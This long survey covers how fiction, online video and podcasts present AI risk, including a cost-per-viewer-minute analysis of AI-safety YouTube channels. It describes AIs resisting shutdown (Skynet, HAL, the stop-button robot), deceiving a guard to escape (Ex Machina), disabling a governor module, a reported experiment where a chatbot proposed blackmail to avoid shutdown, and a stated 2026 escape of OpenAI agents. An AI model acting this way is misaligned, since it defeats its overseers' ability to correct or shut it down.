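In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), an American defence computer called Skynet starts a nuclear war and later sends a robot assassin back from 2029 to kill the mother of the man who will lead the human resistance. *Terminator 2* (1991) gives Skynet a more interesting motive than the hatred of humans most people remember. When it becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it launches missiles to stop them. Avoiding shutdown is one of the intermediate goals that Bostrom expects almost any capable system to have. The war that follows fits his argument badly, because Skynet's robots fight guerrillas for decades and lose, whereas a system that could outplan humanity would avoid a fight it might lose.

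HAL 9000, the computer that runs a Jupiter-bound spacecraft in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), becomes dangerous because its instructions conflict, not because it is malicious. Its designers built it to report information accurately, but the mission's planners told it to hide the purpose of the voyage from the two astronauts who are awake. The film barely explains this conflict, but Arthur C. Clarke's novel and the sequel *2010* do. HAL reads the astronauts' lips as they discuss disconnecting it, then kills one of them and the three crew members in hibernation. Of the older films, this one comes closest to Russell's worry about fixed objectives, because people gave a capable system instructions that seemed reasonable and got a result none of them wanted. HAL also resists shutdown for the reason Bostrom gives, since a disconnected computer cannot complete its mission.

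Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014) is about a machine that deceives a person to escape. Nathan, the head of a search company, asks a young programmer called Caleb to judge whether a robot named Ava has a mind. Ava, who is confined behind glass, persuades Caleb that she cares for him and that Nathan will soon erase her, so Caleb reprograms the locks. She then kills Nathan and leaves Caleb trapped in the building. Nathan had explained shortly before that the real test was whether she could use Caleb to get out. Bostrom distrusts confinement for the same reason, because a clever AI can manipulate its human guards. But Ava has a woman's face and an abusive jailer, so many viewers will take her side, which makes the film hard to use as a warning about machines with alien goals.

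Only the browser game *Universal Paperclips* (2017), designed by Frank Lantz, is about an AI that is simply indifferent to humans. The player is an AI that makes paperclips, at first one click at a time. It earns money, buys machines and gains "trust", which it can exchange for processors and memory. The player can gain trust by solving human problems, and a cure for male pattern baldness earns more than a cure for cancer. Eventually the player releases a fleet of hypnotic drones. The displays for money and public demand disappear, and the player starts using the Earth as raw material. Nobody fights back, and the game never shows a death. By the end the player has sent self-copying probes through the universe, used up all its matter, and dismantled the AI's own memory to make the last few of 30 septendecillion paperclips (a 3 followed by 55 zeros).

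Universal Paperclips is faithful to Bostrom's thought experiment, but it also makes players want the number of paperclips to rise and stop thinking about the people, which his text cannot do. Players also learn why an AI might behave helpfully while it is weak. The game doesn't show how a system would come to have such a goal, and the films do little better. Skynet becomes self-aware, HAL follows orders, Ava wants freedom much as a person would, and somebody has told the paperclip machine what to make. None of these works shows a training process producing a goal that nobody chose, which is the step that MIRI and Thorstad argue about most.

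Popular fiction also rarely shows people gradually handing over control. Pixar's *WALL-E* (2008) is an exception. Its passengers have let machines do everything for so long that they can barely walk, and an autopilot keeps them in space because of an order several centuries old. Many fictional machines are friendly. Duck of Minerva's *Beyond Robopocalypticism* (2013) disputes the common claim that American science fiction teaches audiences to fear robots. It argues that the genre also contains many benign killer robots, which people seem to forget when they worry about weapons. Even the *Terminator* series has one, since Arnold Schwarzenegger's robot is the hero of the second film.

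### Film, television and games in 2025 and 2026

Recent stories use the same few mechanisms as earlier ones, but more of them are set in a world where AI is an ordinary product. In *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (May 2025), an AI called the Entity takes over one country's nuclear weapons after another and wants a secure bunker in which to survive the war it is about to start. The plan makes sense as a way to stay in operation, but the film never gives the Entity much reason to want everyone dead. In *Tron: Ares* (October 2025), the program Athena resembles HAL. She has orders to succeed by any means and kills her commander's mother for getting in the way.

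*M3GAN 2.0* (June 2025) turns the killer doll of the first film into a protector, as *Terminator 2* did with its robot, and sets her against a military android. A campaigner against AI turns out to have been steering the android to frighten the public. This plot resembles the sceptics' charge that somebody is manufacturing fear of AI, although the film also shows a robot that is dangerous.

"Plaything", an April 2025 episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, is closer to the escape in *Ex Machina*. A games reviewer in the 1990s becomes devoted to a colony of digital creatures, who never need to force him to help them. He spends decades giving them better hardware, then gets himself arrested so he can show a police camera a coded drawing that lets the creatures into the state's computers. Alongside the episode, Netflix released a mobile game in which players raise the same creatures.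 In Apple's series *Murderbot*, which began a month later, a security robot secretly disables the device that makes it obey, then mostly wants to watch soap operas. The premise is a joke about the idea that freedom from control leads to conquest, and is close in spirit to Thorstad's objection to instrumental convergence.

In *Mercy*, released in January 2026, a detective has ninety minutes to prove his innocence to an AI judge. The film is about people giving authority to software, which concerns Narayanan and Kapoor more than Yudkowsky. In Gore Verbinski's comedy *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die*, released a month later, a man from the future tries to recruit the customers of a Los Angeles diner to fight a rogue AI, though much of the film is about people who cannot put down their phones. Capcom's game *Pragmata*, released in April, puts an astronaut and a childlike android on a lunar station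 whose controlling AI has become hostile. The player fights the machines by shooting them, and a game in which the player had no chance against them would be hard to sell.

Writers who take the researchers' argument seriously soon run into this difficulty. The short film *Writing Doom*, which found its audience online, is about a group of television writers trying to overcome it.

### Whether fiction changes attitudes

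Political scientists have studied this question through autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners who want a ban call them "killer robots", and newspapers often illustrate articles about them with pictures from *The Terminator*. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, whose book is quoted in ICDS (2018), wonders whether anyone would fear such weapons if Cameron had never made the films.

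Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested the idea with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and described the results on Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public. They asked people which films and series they had seen from a list of popular science fiction, including several with killer robots. Half the sample got this list before the questions about autonomous weapons and the other half afterwards, so only the first group answered those questions with the fiction fresh in mind. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed the answers.

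Neither the wording nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, but answering the film questions first strengthened this opposition only among the heaviest viewers. When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or practical objections to letting machines decide whom to kill. An earlier survey by Carpenter also found that the phrase "killer robots" did not change support for a campaign to ban the weapons, although it did seem to affect media coverage of the campaign.

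These results count against the idea that activists frighten the public by borrowing an image from fiction. They are weaker evidence about the effects of a lifetime of exposure to fiction. Young and Carpenter reminded people of films that nearly everyone already knew, rather than showing them a film, and people who have known the Terminator since childhood may not need reminding. There is also no comparison group of Americans who grew up without the character. With about 500 people in each half of the study, a difference of less than roughly six percentage points would be hard to tell from chance.

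Young and Carpenter randomly assigned the order of the questions but not how many films people had seen, so the finding about heavy viewers may reflect existing differences in politics or interest in technology among people who choose to watch a lot of science fiction. The stronger reaction to the reminder is better evidence because the reminder was randomly assigned, but it comes from a small part of the sample. Research on opinions about weapons that exist, or nearly exist, may also be of limited use for understanding opinions on superintelligence, which most people have less information about.

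Psychologists have proposed that a film with a likeable humanoid robot can have the opposite effect, making people more willing to accept one in real life by giving an unfamiliar machine some meaning. If both frightening and sympathetic stories influence audiences, their effects might cancel out in a national average, and a survey that counts all science fiction together would miss them.

### President Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

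The best-known story about a film influencing AI policy concerns President Biden, who signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *Biden signing new AI order*, that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David one weekend. In the opening minutes, the film's AI, the Entity, sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, watched the film with Biden and said that if the president had not already been worried about AI, it gave him "plenty more to worry about".

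Other outlets made more of this. Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity "helped inspire" the order, and The A.V. Club went further with the headline *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission*. Reed, however, assumed that Biden was already concerned. Boak and O'Brien describe months of preparation in which his science advisers and his cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings, and he saw fake pictures of himself and his dog and heard software clone a voice from three seconds of speech. In June 2023, the month before the film opened, he told civil society advocates in San Francisco to take as long as they needed because the subject was important.

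The film may have made Biden's concern more vivid. The Entity works largely by falsifying digital information, which is close to the faked voices and images that Boak and O'Brien say led Biden to make labelling AI content a priority. But the evidence is one aide's comment about one evening, and the other reasons given in the same report are enough to explain the order.

### *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*

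*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* contains almost no AI, but it has the best claim of any fiction to have brought people into the AI safety field. Yudkowsky published it free online between February 2010 and March 2015, in 122 chapters and more than 660,000 words. In his version, Harry's aunt Petunia has married a professor, and Harry grows up reading science books. At Hogwarts he and Hermione investigate magic by running experiments on spells. He tries to talk Draco Malfoy out of his father's beliefs about blood purity, and he becomes the favourite pupil of Professor Quirrell, who is secretly Voldemort. After Hermione dies, Harry refuses to accept that death is permanent, and she eventually returns.

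Harry is meant to be a flawed reasoner who charges ahead and makes mistakes, and Quirrell is an older, more evil version of him. In a 2025 interview titled *HPMOR*, Yudkowsky told Gretta that Harry is Yudkowsky at eighteen with "all the brakes taken off". Readers see Harry form a guess, work out what it predicts, and drop it when the prediction fails. They also learn about psychological findings on common errors of judgement and about Bayesian reasoning, which means adjusting confidence in a belief in proportion to the evidence.

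Yudkowsky also planted enough clues for readers to solve the plot in advance. Near the end, he left Harry surrounded by armed enemies and threatened a shorter and sadder ending unless readers found a way out within sixty hours, which they did.

The work reached a large audience, though nobody has a good count. In 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruism grantmaker, estimated its readership at hundreds of thousands or more and noted that it had more reviews than any other Harry Potter story on its host site. Some readers disliked it intensely. The blogger su3su2u1 gave it 1.5 out of 5 in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review*, while admitting that some of its changes to J. K. Rowling's world were clever.

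A story about wizards could lead readers to the subject of AI risk in several ways. Most simply, Yudkowsky published it under the name "Less Wrong", so anyone who finished it and wanted more could easily find the forum, where AI was a constant subject. The story's style of reasoning may matter too. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), a public explanation of one round of grants, the fund manager Oliver Habryka writes that the early arguments for AI risk were hard to test by experiment and seemed "weird" to many people. They caught on among people used to following a long chain of reasoning to an odd conclusion, and the story's more than one hundred chapters give readers some practice at this.

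The story also presents a moral outlook through Harry, who cares about all of humanity, including people not yet born, and thinks he has to deal with a danger if nobody else is doing so. One organiser who has spent years giving away the Russian edition considers this outlook the story's main effect on readers, well ahead of any technical ideas they pick up.

The story contains some technical ideas that are easy to miss. TV Tropes, a fan-written encyclopedia of storytelling, points out that the magic mirror creates a reality based on "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's name for what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. He once proposed it as a goal for a superintelligence. Late in the story, Voldemort hears a prophecy that Harry will end the world and forces him to swear a magically binding oath against it. Voldemort has to word the oath so that Harry,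 who is very clever, cannot satisfy it and still cause a disaster. This is a version of the alignment problem in which Harry takes the place of the AI, so some readers will meet the idea here first.

Testimony about the influence of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* is striking but hard to weigh. The story's Scene Wiki entry quotes Scott Alexander, who says he still meets MIT students who publicly credit an adviser with leading them to AI safety but privately admit that "it was the fanfic". *The end is nigh*, the Spectator's hostile review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says the story inspired Caroline Ellison, who ran the trading firm at the centre of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency collapse, and the activist known as Ziz, whose group stands accused of a string of killings. Both writers started with people who had become notable and looked back at what they had read.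 The great majority of readers presumably went on with their lives. Surveys of people in the field, covered later under careers, are less selective, but a teenager who enjoys a very long story about the scientific method might have found LessWrong without it.

### Free copies for olympiad students

In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund's managers recommended a $28,000 grant to give printed copies to participants in the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and the International Mathematical Olympiad planned for St Petersburg in 2020. The organisers would hand out the books as prizes to about 650 people, at roughly $43 each. The fund never paid the grant because a private donor covered the cost before the charity responsible for the fund had decided whether to approve it.

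Habryka argued that olympiad students are very able and have not yet chosen a university or a career, so a book that changes how they think could matter a great deal. As evidence, he said many of the best people in his community, including some of the grant-makers, had come in through the book, though such people are also the most likely to overrate it. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that nobody had shown it would do more for these students than other books or other uses of the money. Habryka himself called the team the weakest part of the proposal because he did not know them, but he took some comfort from their coordination with the group behind a successful Russian printing. A leader of that group has since written that no such coordination took place. The pandemic moved the 2020 olympiad online, and no published follow-up shows what the grant achieved.

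The Russian group's own project was much larger and used no effective altruist money. Fans crowdfunded about 21,000 copies, each in three hardcover volumes. Since December 2022 the organisers have sent sets to winners of Russian and international olympiads who ask for them. *What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR*, posted in May 2026, reports that more than half of those who rated the book gave it ten out of ten, and that 5,500 sets were left. The post doesn't give the number of respondents, and students who ask for a very long book and return a feedback form are likely to be the ones who enjoyed it.

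A better test came when the organisers offered a Russian edition of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to about 1,700 olympiad winners who already had the Harry Potter story. Within days they had sent out 173 printed and 43 electronic copies, enough for about one in eight of the winners. That is a high response to an email, and it shows that some readers of the fiction will accept a free book that makes the argument. It does not show that the story made them more likely to accept, because there was no similar offer to students who had never received it.

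### Stories with more AI in them

*Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), by Iceman, is *My Little Pony* fan fiction about an AI called CelestAI, which a games studio builds to run an online pony world. Its one goal, as quoted by TV Tropes, is to "satisfy everybody's values through friendship and ponies", always with their consent. CelestAI follows this wording literally. It concludes that it can satisfy people best by moving their minds into its simulation, and it becomes so persuasive that almost everyone eventually agrees to go. It creates pony friends for each of them, and *Varieties of Doom* points out that these ponies are full people with the same moral worth as the original humans. Meanwhile, it takes apart the Earth for material, and later other planets, including some with intelligent life that its goal does not cover.

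CelestAI's goal comes close to capturing human welfare, unlike the paperclip machine's, and the people inside the simulation are happy. The story therefore shows better than the paperclip example why "just tell it to make people happy" might not be a safe instruction. It is also easier to misread. According to TV Tropes, some fans thought it described somewhere they would like to live and had to be told it was a horror story. Perhaps they were not entirely wrong, since the story is disturbing partly because CelestAI's offer is a good one.

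Later writers put AI research into their fiction. In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen describes a training run that produces a system which has read about paperclip maximisers, considers that it might be one, and acts accordingly. The story links to technical papers to support many of the steps and, unlike the films, shows the dangerous goal emerging from training. *The Best of All Possible Worlds*, by the economist Growiec (2025), opens its story about AI destroying humanity with a summary of expert opinion and forecasts. Both stories are more accurate than *The Terminator*, but they suit readers who already care about the subject.

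### Making the danger imaginable, or making it look like fantasy

*The real fanfic is the friends we made along the way*, a LessWrong post, argues that accuracy may matter less than rationalists think. It says that Yudkowsky often criticizes *Terminator 2* for teaching audiences to expect stupid machines whose robot soldiers people can defeat, but that the film has probably done more than anything else to make ordinary people worry about AI. *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact* (Menadue, 2017) similarly argues that the Terminator can help the real debate about autonomous weapons. Someone who has seen the film does not need to be told what losing control of a machine would mean.

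This has caused problems for many people in the field. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, said in his 2019 application to the Long-Term Future Fund that he aimed, among other things, to show technically minded young people that the subject was a real field of research and "not scifi speculation". People who expect a Terminator can also easily object that computers do not hate anybody, or that robots are still clumsy. These objections can both be true, but the argument for AI risk does not depend on hatred or robots.

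The two claims are compatible because the same film can easily produce both familiarity and misunderstanding. But the little evidence available, including Young and Carpenter's survey, suggests that fiction affects public opinion less than people on both sides assume. The timing of public concern suggests the same. Audiences had known Skynet for more than forty years before alarm surged in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped. Decades of films may have made that news easier to picture, but they had not produced the same alarm on their own.

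## Online video: views, watch time and cost

YouTube and TikTok record how often people play a video and how long they watch, which publishers can't do for books. Several people who make videos about AI risk have also published what they spent, so it is possible to estimate watch time per dollar.

### How the main channels explain the argument

Robert Miles was the first YouTuber to specialise in AI safety. He usually explains one concept per video, talking to the camera. In a well-known appearance on Computerphile, a general computer science channel, he describes a robot that is fetching tea and is about to step on a baby. Its owner reaches for the stop button, and the robot fights back, as the paperclip machine would. Miles then tries some fixes. If the robot values being off as much as delivering tea, it will immediately press the button itself, because that is easier. If it values being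 off less, it will still try to keep its owner from pressing the button. Few films have time to show obvious fixes failing one after another.

In September 2025, Miles gave his own figures in a comment on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, the Effective Altruism Forum version of a study of video costs. People had watched his channel for 773,130 hours, or about 46 million minutes. He estimated that they had watched his Computerphile videos for another 97 million minutes.

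Rational Animations makes narrated cartoons, both essays and stories. One adapts a story by Yudkowsky in which humans discover that beings who think much more slowly than they do are running their world as a simulation. The humans use a few clues to work out how to escape. The audience sympathises with them, and they are in the position of an AI that its makers have confined.

AI in Context makes long documentaries. It belongs to 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation that gives career advice. In *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, Chana and Floyd promised videos about the risks of AI and what people can do about them. In the first video, Aric Floyd uses pieces on a board to act out *AI 2027*, a forecast in which a race between American and Chinese companies ends with AI in control. The video had passed 10 million views by early 2026. *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi*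 introduces the second video, which is about the week Musk's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". That video passed 3 million views.

The team later felt that the channel's first two videos, which millions of people watched, had touched on its central message without making the complete case for existential risk. The third video therefore adapts the Sable story from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and includes interviews with Soares and with people who hold other views of the book.

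Drew Spartz also tells stories about how AI could take over. His channel, called AI Species or simply Species, had more than 300,000 subscribers in April 2026. One of his videos described an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid shutdown. The video flopped at first. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), Spartz then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder" because of a detail he found deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video eventually got 10 million views.

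AI in Context experiments with titles and thumbnails more systematically. *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails* describes dozens of versions of each video's thumbnail, most of them made after launch. The team shows rival versions to different viewers for about six hours and keeps the one that does best. Big text and graphs both work well. A view count therefore depends a lot on the title and thumbnail, and is poor evidence of how good the explanation is.

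### Short clips and general science channels

Michael Trazzi, who hosts a podcast about AI safety, mostly posts excerpts from other people's interviews on his TikTok account. His most popular clip had 1.4 million views by September 2025. About 15 per cent of viewers watched to the end, and roughly 11,000 people, under one per cent, started following the account.

Others pay established creators to make clips. In *The first AI Safety Creator Affiliate Program*, Singh (2025) puts the usual rate for short videos at $2 to $5 per thousand views and reports more than a million views from the first ten creators. Singh also helped start the Frame Fellowship, which brought 11 creators to San Francisco in early 2026. According to *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, they made more than 260 pieces in eight weeks and drew an estimated 7 million views. That is about 27,000 views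 per piece, although a few hits may account for most of the total. *Meet the Fellows* announced a second group of 14 creators.

Frame required its first fellows to devote 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society. The organisers of another bootcamp, which Transformer covered in *Plz Don't Kill Us*, tried hard to convince creators that they did not have to post about AI at all. The organisers thought creators would make more authentic videos about AI without pressure.

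General science channels can reach far more people than a campaign group can on its own. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own channel in 2025 and early 2026. One video it paid another channel to make got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science show SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million. Similarly, Miles estimates that people spent twice as long watching him on Computerphile as on his own channel. Campaigners have also approached the hosts of Veritasium, which has more than 20 million subscribers.

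Presenters of sponsored videos do not necessarily share the sponsor's views. Hank Green, SciShow's best-known presenter, told reporters that he took all sides seriously but leaned toward thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone.

Videos about AI risk are a small part of what people watch about AI. *Memes > Doom*, published in June 2026, covers about 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos from that year, with more than 2 billion views between them. Videos that embraced AI outnumbered those that resisted it by about three to one, and the largest group was jokes and visual effects. Existential risk accounted for 8 per cent of the views among the resisting videos, well behind complaints that AI steals from artists. If views also split three to one, existential risk had about 2 per cent of the total, or some 40 million views. This is a rough estimate, because the researchers found videos by keyword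 and used language models to sort them. Many of the most popular videos on existential risk were of famous people, such as Hinton, giving their opinions.

### A price for attention

In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (September 2025), Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch tried to work out which channels give donors the most for their money. They modelled their approach on GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes the reasoning behind its estimates. Chen helps run Manifund, a site where donors fund projects including AI safety videos, and Abramovitch helps decide where some of that money goes. They could therefore use the answer in their own work, and may have had some reason to hope that videos would do well.

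Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The first three terms give the total time people spent watching. Qa is the value of the audience, where a person chosen at random from the world scores 1 and most channels should score between 1 and 10. Qf is fidelity, or how well the video conveys its message and how important that message is. An average Robert Miles video scores 1, and another video scores 0.5 if a donor would trade two minutes of it for one minute of Miles. Qm is agreement, which runs from −1 to 1. If a donor most wants viewers to change careers and thinks a call to pause AI is half as useful, they would score a video calling for a pause at 0.5.

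Abramovitch wrote a program to collect view counts and video lengths from YouTube. He assumed that the average viewer watched a third of each video, unless the creator sent him better figures. He estimated costs from grant records and creators' own accounts, added a market wage for unpaid work, and subtracted income from advertisements and sponsors.

Rational Animations had spent about $4.4 million in grants, more than all the other channels combined. Spartz had spent $100,000 on his videos, plus a year of his own time, which he valued at another $100,000. The first AI in Context video cost $126,000, including staff. Abramovitch estimated Miles's costs at $1 million, based on $100,000 a year for ten years.

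Good channels came out at about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar, or two and a half to five hours. Abramovitch compared this with simply buying attention:

- Paying people the average world income of about $6 an hour to watch videos would buy 10 minutes per dollar.
- Promoting a video on YouTube costs about three cents for 15 seconds of viewing, which is about 8 minutes per dollar.
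- A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement in 2025 cost $8 million and reached 120 million people. That is also about 8 minutes per dollar, or 24 if an American viewer counts three times as much as an average person.

The gap is large, but the comparison is biased towards the channels. Abramovitch gave every channel's audience a weight of at least 2, while the first two alternatives have no quality weight. He also studied channels that had already found an audience. One reader of the study noted that a donor who funds new channels will pay for some that fail.

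A simpler version of the calculation leaves out the quality weights. In *Writing Doom* (2024), Suzy Shepherd's 27-minute film about television writers, somebody keeps suggesting ways for the heroes to beat a superintelligence, and a colleague explains why each one would not work. The film had 507,000 views when a reader of the study put it through the formula, and won a $20,000 prize. If the average viewer watched a third of it,

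507,000 × 27 × ⅓ ÷ $20,000 ≈ 228 viewer-minutes per dollar.

That would put a film by one director on par with the better channels. But $20,000 is the amount Shepherd won, and the reader who made the estimate did not know whether it covered her expenses and time. If the real cost was $60,000, the estimate falls to 76. If viewers watched an eighth of the film on average, it falls to about 86 even at a cost of $20,000.

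### What the creators disputed

The study drew 59 comments on the forum, several from people it had ranked. It gave Trazzi's TikTok account a score of 18, which he recalculated as 389. He said the study had understated his viewing time by a factor of ten. He also put his costs at $8,000, for the four weeks he had worked under a grant, while Abramovitch had counted $24,000.

Abramovitch replied that he had asked Trazzi for viewer-minutes but received view counts, so he had to estimate the minutes. He defended counting unpaid work as a cost and raised the cost figure to $26,000. He argued that if unpaid work were treated as free, anyone could improve their score by not paying themselves for a while. This argument seems right for a donor deciding what to support over several years.

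Dividing Trazzi's later count of 4.15 million minutes by Abramovitch's cost figure of $26,000 gives the clips about 160 viewer-minutes per dollar before any quality weights. Abramovitch had given them an overall weight of 0.1, which lowers the score to 16, while Trazzi eventually proposed a weight of 1, which leaves it at 160. Their disagreement over quality therefore changes the result tenfold, as much as the error in the data did.

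Trazzi also pointed out that the 17 million views listed for the Future of Life Institute's podcast were for the institute's whole channel. About 12 million came from three videos on autonomous weapons and nuclear war, and the podcast itself had closer to one million. Abramovitch said he had meant to count the whole channel, but Trazzi thought the $500,000 budget he compared with those views was for the podcast alone.

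Miles calculated that the study had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12 to 15. Part of the difference was cost, which the study put at $1 million, although his grants came to only about $300,000. Chen answered that the $1 million included the value of the years Miles had worked without funding, which is how the study treated everyone. Most of the rest came from Computerphile, another channel, which the study had left out. Whether Miles should get full credit for an audience that Computerphile had built is a matter of judgement, but a donor who ignored that channel would miss most of what he has achieved.

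Trazzi also doubted that people watch a third of a long podcast. Viewers watched an average of 12 per cent of his own most popular episodes, compared with about 40 per cent of a good 12-minute video. Abramovitch had real figures for some channels and defended using them where available, but this meant comparing measured channels with estimated ones. The one-third assumption fits documentaries well. Viewers watched an average of 29 per cent of the first AI in Context video and 35 per cent of the second.

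The assumption causes the largest errors when a channel buys views. Suppose a podcaster pays three cents each time YouTube shows someone 15 seconds of an hour-long episode. The formula counts each view as 20 minutes, so the advertising appears to buy 667 viewer-minutes per dollar when it buys about 8. Trazzi suspected that some podcasts in the ranking had promoted episodes this way, because they had very few likes for their number of views. Abramovitch and Chen saw nothing wrong with paying for promotion, since the payment counts as a cost. That is a good answer for channels that supplied their true viewing time, but not for the others. Chen agreed that people who see an advertisement are usually less interested than people who chose to watch.

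### How much a minute is worth

The study's most contested weight was the 12 it gave Miles's audience, compared with 4 for Rational Animations. Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched, and every one of them named Miles first. Three said they worked in the field because of him. But Abramovitch found about 46 of the 50 at a San Francisco workspace and a weekly social event. Trazzi objected that people there would naturally think of Miles, who had been doing this longest and shows his face. The poll is decent evidence that Miles reaches people who might work on AI safety, but weak evidence about whom Rational Animations reaches.

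Michael Dickens, another commenter, questioned the use of minutes at all. He suspected that the hundredth minute someone watches matters far less than the first, in which case the formula overrates long videos. Using the study's original data, he ranked the channels by views per dollar instead:

| Channel | Cost in the study | Views per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Trazzi's TikTok clips | $24,000 | 217 |
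| AI in Context | $126,000 | 36 |
| AI Species | $200,000 | 35 |
| Robert Miles | $1 million | 7 |
| Rational Animations | $4.4 million | 5 |

Short clips come first here by a wide margin, although the study had concluded that they were among the less cost-effective formats. Abramovitch asked when anyone had taken action because of a video under a minute long. He thought value rose a little more slowly than viewing time, and said he would take 5 or 6 million people watching for an hour over 100 million watching for two minutes. Spartz added that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short clip, because its makers have little influence over what their audience does. Prices set by companies selling products may be a poor guide to who will change their mind about AI, but they at least reflect what viewers went on to do. In defense of clips, one commenter argued that they may be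 the first thing a person hears about AI safety, while people who sit through a long podcast mostly agree already.

Another commenter compared viewer-minutes to counting the bed nets a charity hands out without asking how many cases of malaria it prevented. The best counterexample to the measure is a video by Siliconversations, an animation channel with about 150,000 subscribers, that urged viewers to email their political representatives. It led to at least 2,000 emails from about 80,000 views, or roughly one for every 40 views. ControlAI, which ran the emailing tool, told Trazzi that its collaboration with the much bigger channel Rational Animations had produced far fewer emails. Trazzi attributed the difference to Siliconversations devoting its entire video to the request. The collaboration would still score much higher on viewer-minutes. Trazzi acknowledged that it may also have begun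 to change some viewers' minds more slowly, which a count of emails would not detect.

### Later figures and attempts at a better measure

80,000 Hours has since published enough data to check how stable these scores are. By December 2025 people had watched the *AI 2027* video for 1.4 million hours, and the organisation now put its cost at about $160,000, which gives 525 viewer-minutes per dollar without quality weights. The MechaHitler video cost slightly more and got 419,000 hours, or 144 viewer-minutes per dollar. This was a little over a quarter of the first video's figure, though the same team did roughly the same amount of work on each. A team member had warned in the comments on the study that a drop like this was likely, because the first video was exceptionally successful. Expensive videos can be good value, as Chen inferred from that success, but a donor should expect something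 closer to the second result.

80,000 Hours also estimated how much it values an hour of viewing compared with an hour spent reading its website. Its estimates ranged from a third as much to a three-hundredth. The organisation considers the videos worth making even at the low end, but the range is too wide to rank them against other ways of reaching people.

Trazzi proposed replacing viewing time with the proportion of viewers who take the action requested in a video, with extra credit for original ideas and for work that few others are doing. This would have put Siliconversations near the top. It would also give no credit to a video without such a request, and it adds two more weights that people could dispute.

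A student at Berkeley asked for $14,800 on Manifund to test viewers' understanding directly. The student proposed holding eight watch parties of ten people each and recording what participants understood and whether they wanted to know more. Three trained raters would score transcripts and comments, and four experts would check the scoring rules. Eighty volunteers from one university town would not represent YouTube's audience, but their responses could show whether people learn most from the videos they watch longest.

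Mox, a San Francisco workspace that planned a three-month fellowship for twenty video makers, advertised about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar and called it "an opportunity for attention arbitrage".

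## Podcasts: mass-audience interviews and specialist shows

A podcast guest may talk for two or three hours, long enough to go through every step of the argument for AI risk, but whether they do depends largely on what the host asks. Hosts can be compared through their interviews with Daniel Kokotajlo, who has been on at least nine shows, from Joe Rogan's to a podcast about law. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and later led the team that wrote *AI 2027*.

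### The largest shows

The biggest interview shows have covered AI risk for years, mostly with the same few guests.

| Show | Some guests who warn about AI |
|---|---|
| *The Joe Rogan Experience* | Bostrom (2019), Yampolskiy (2025), Kokotajlo (2026) |
| *The Diary of a CEO* | Hinton, Yampolskiy and Russell (2025), Kokotajlo (2026) |
| *Lex Fridman Podcast* | Yudkowsky and Tegmark (2023), Yampolskiy (2024) |
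| *The Ezra Klein Show* | Yudkowsky (2025) |
| *Making Sense*, with Sam Harris | Yudkowsky (2018), Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) |

By late 2025 Rogan had about 20 million subscribers on YouTube. *The Diary of a CEO*, presented by the British entrepreneur Steven Bartlett, had more than 10 million, and Dwarkesh Patel, whose show is more technical, had about 1 million. Subscribers may not watch a given episode, and these figures leave out people who listen only in audio apps.

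Rogan has hosted people with opposite views. In November 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen complained on the show about the Biden administration's attempts to regulate AI. The following June, Rogan spent about twelve minutes of another episode on AI safety and was appalled that a bill in Congress would block regulation for ten years. He did not connect the bill with investors like Andreessen. West (2026) reported in *Controversial Podcaster Joe Rogan Issues Terrifying Warning About Future of AI* that by the end of September 2026 Rogan was telling listeners "We're in trouble".

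Large shows also compete for clicks, and their titles can change a guest's claim. Kokotajlo spent two hours with Bartlett on The Diary Of A CEO in July 2026. The title of the episode, *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* (2026), gives a 70 per cent chance of AI "going horribly wrong", but the description gives a 70 per cent chance of human extinction. The first claim also covers outcomes that people would survive, such as dictatorship. Kokotajlo told Bartlett that the heads of AI companies each fear a rival could become dictator. Lambert complains that people who discuss existential risk often mean very different things by it.

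Newspaper podcasts aren't always more sober. In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked "When will Skynet be fully operational?" in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), after opening with sensible questions about how fast AI was moving and what superintelligence would mean for ordinary people.

### Yudkowsky on *Bankless*, February 2023

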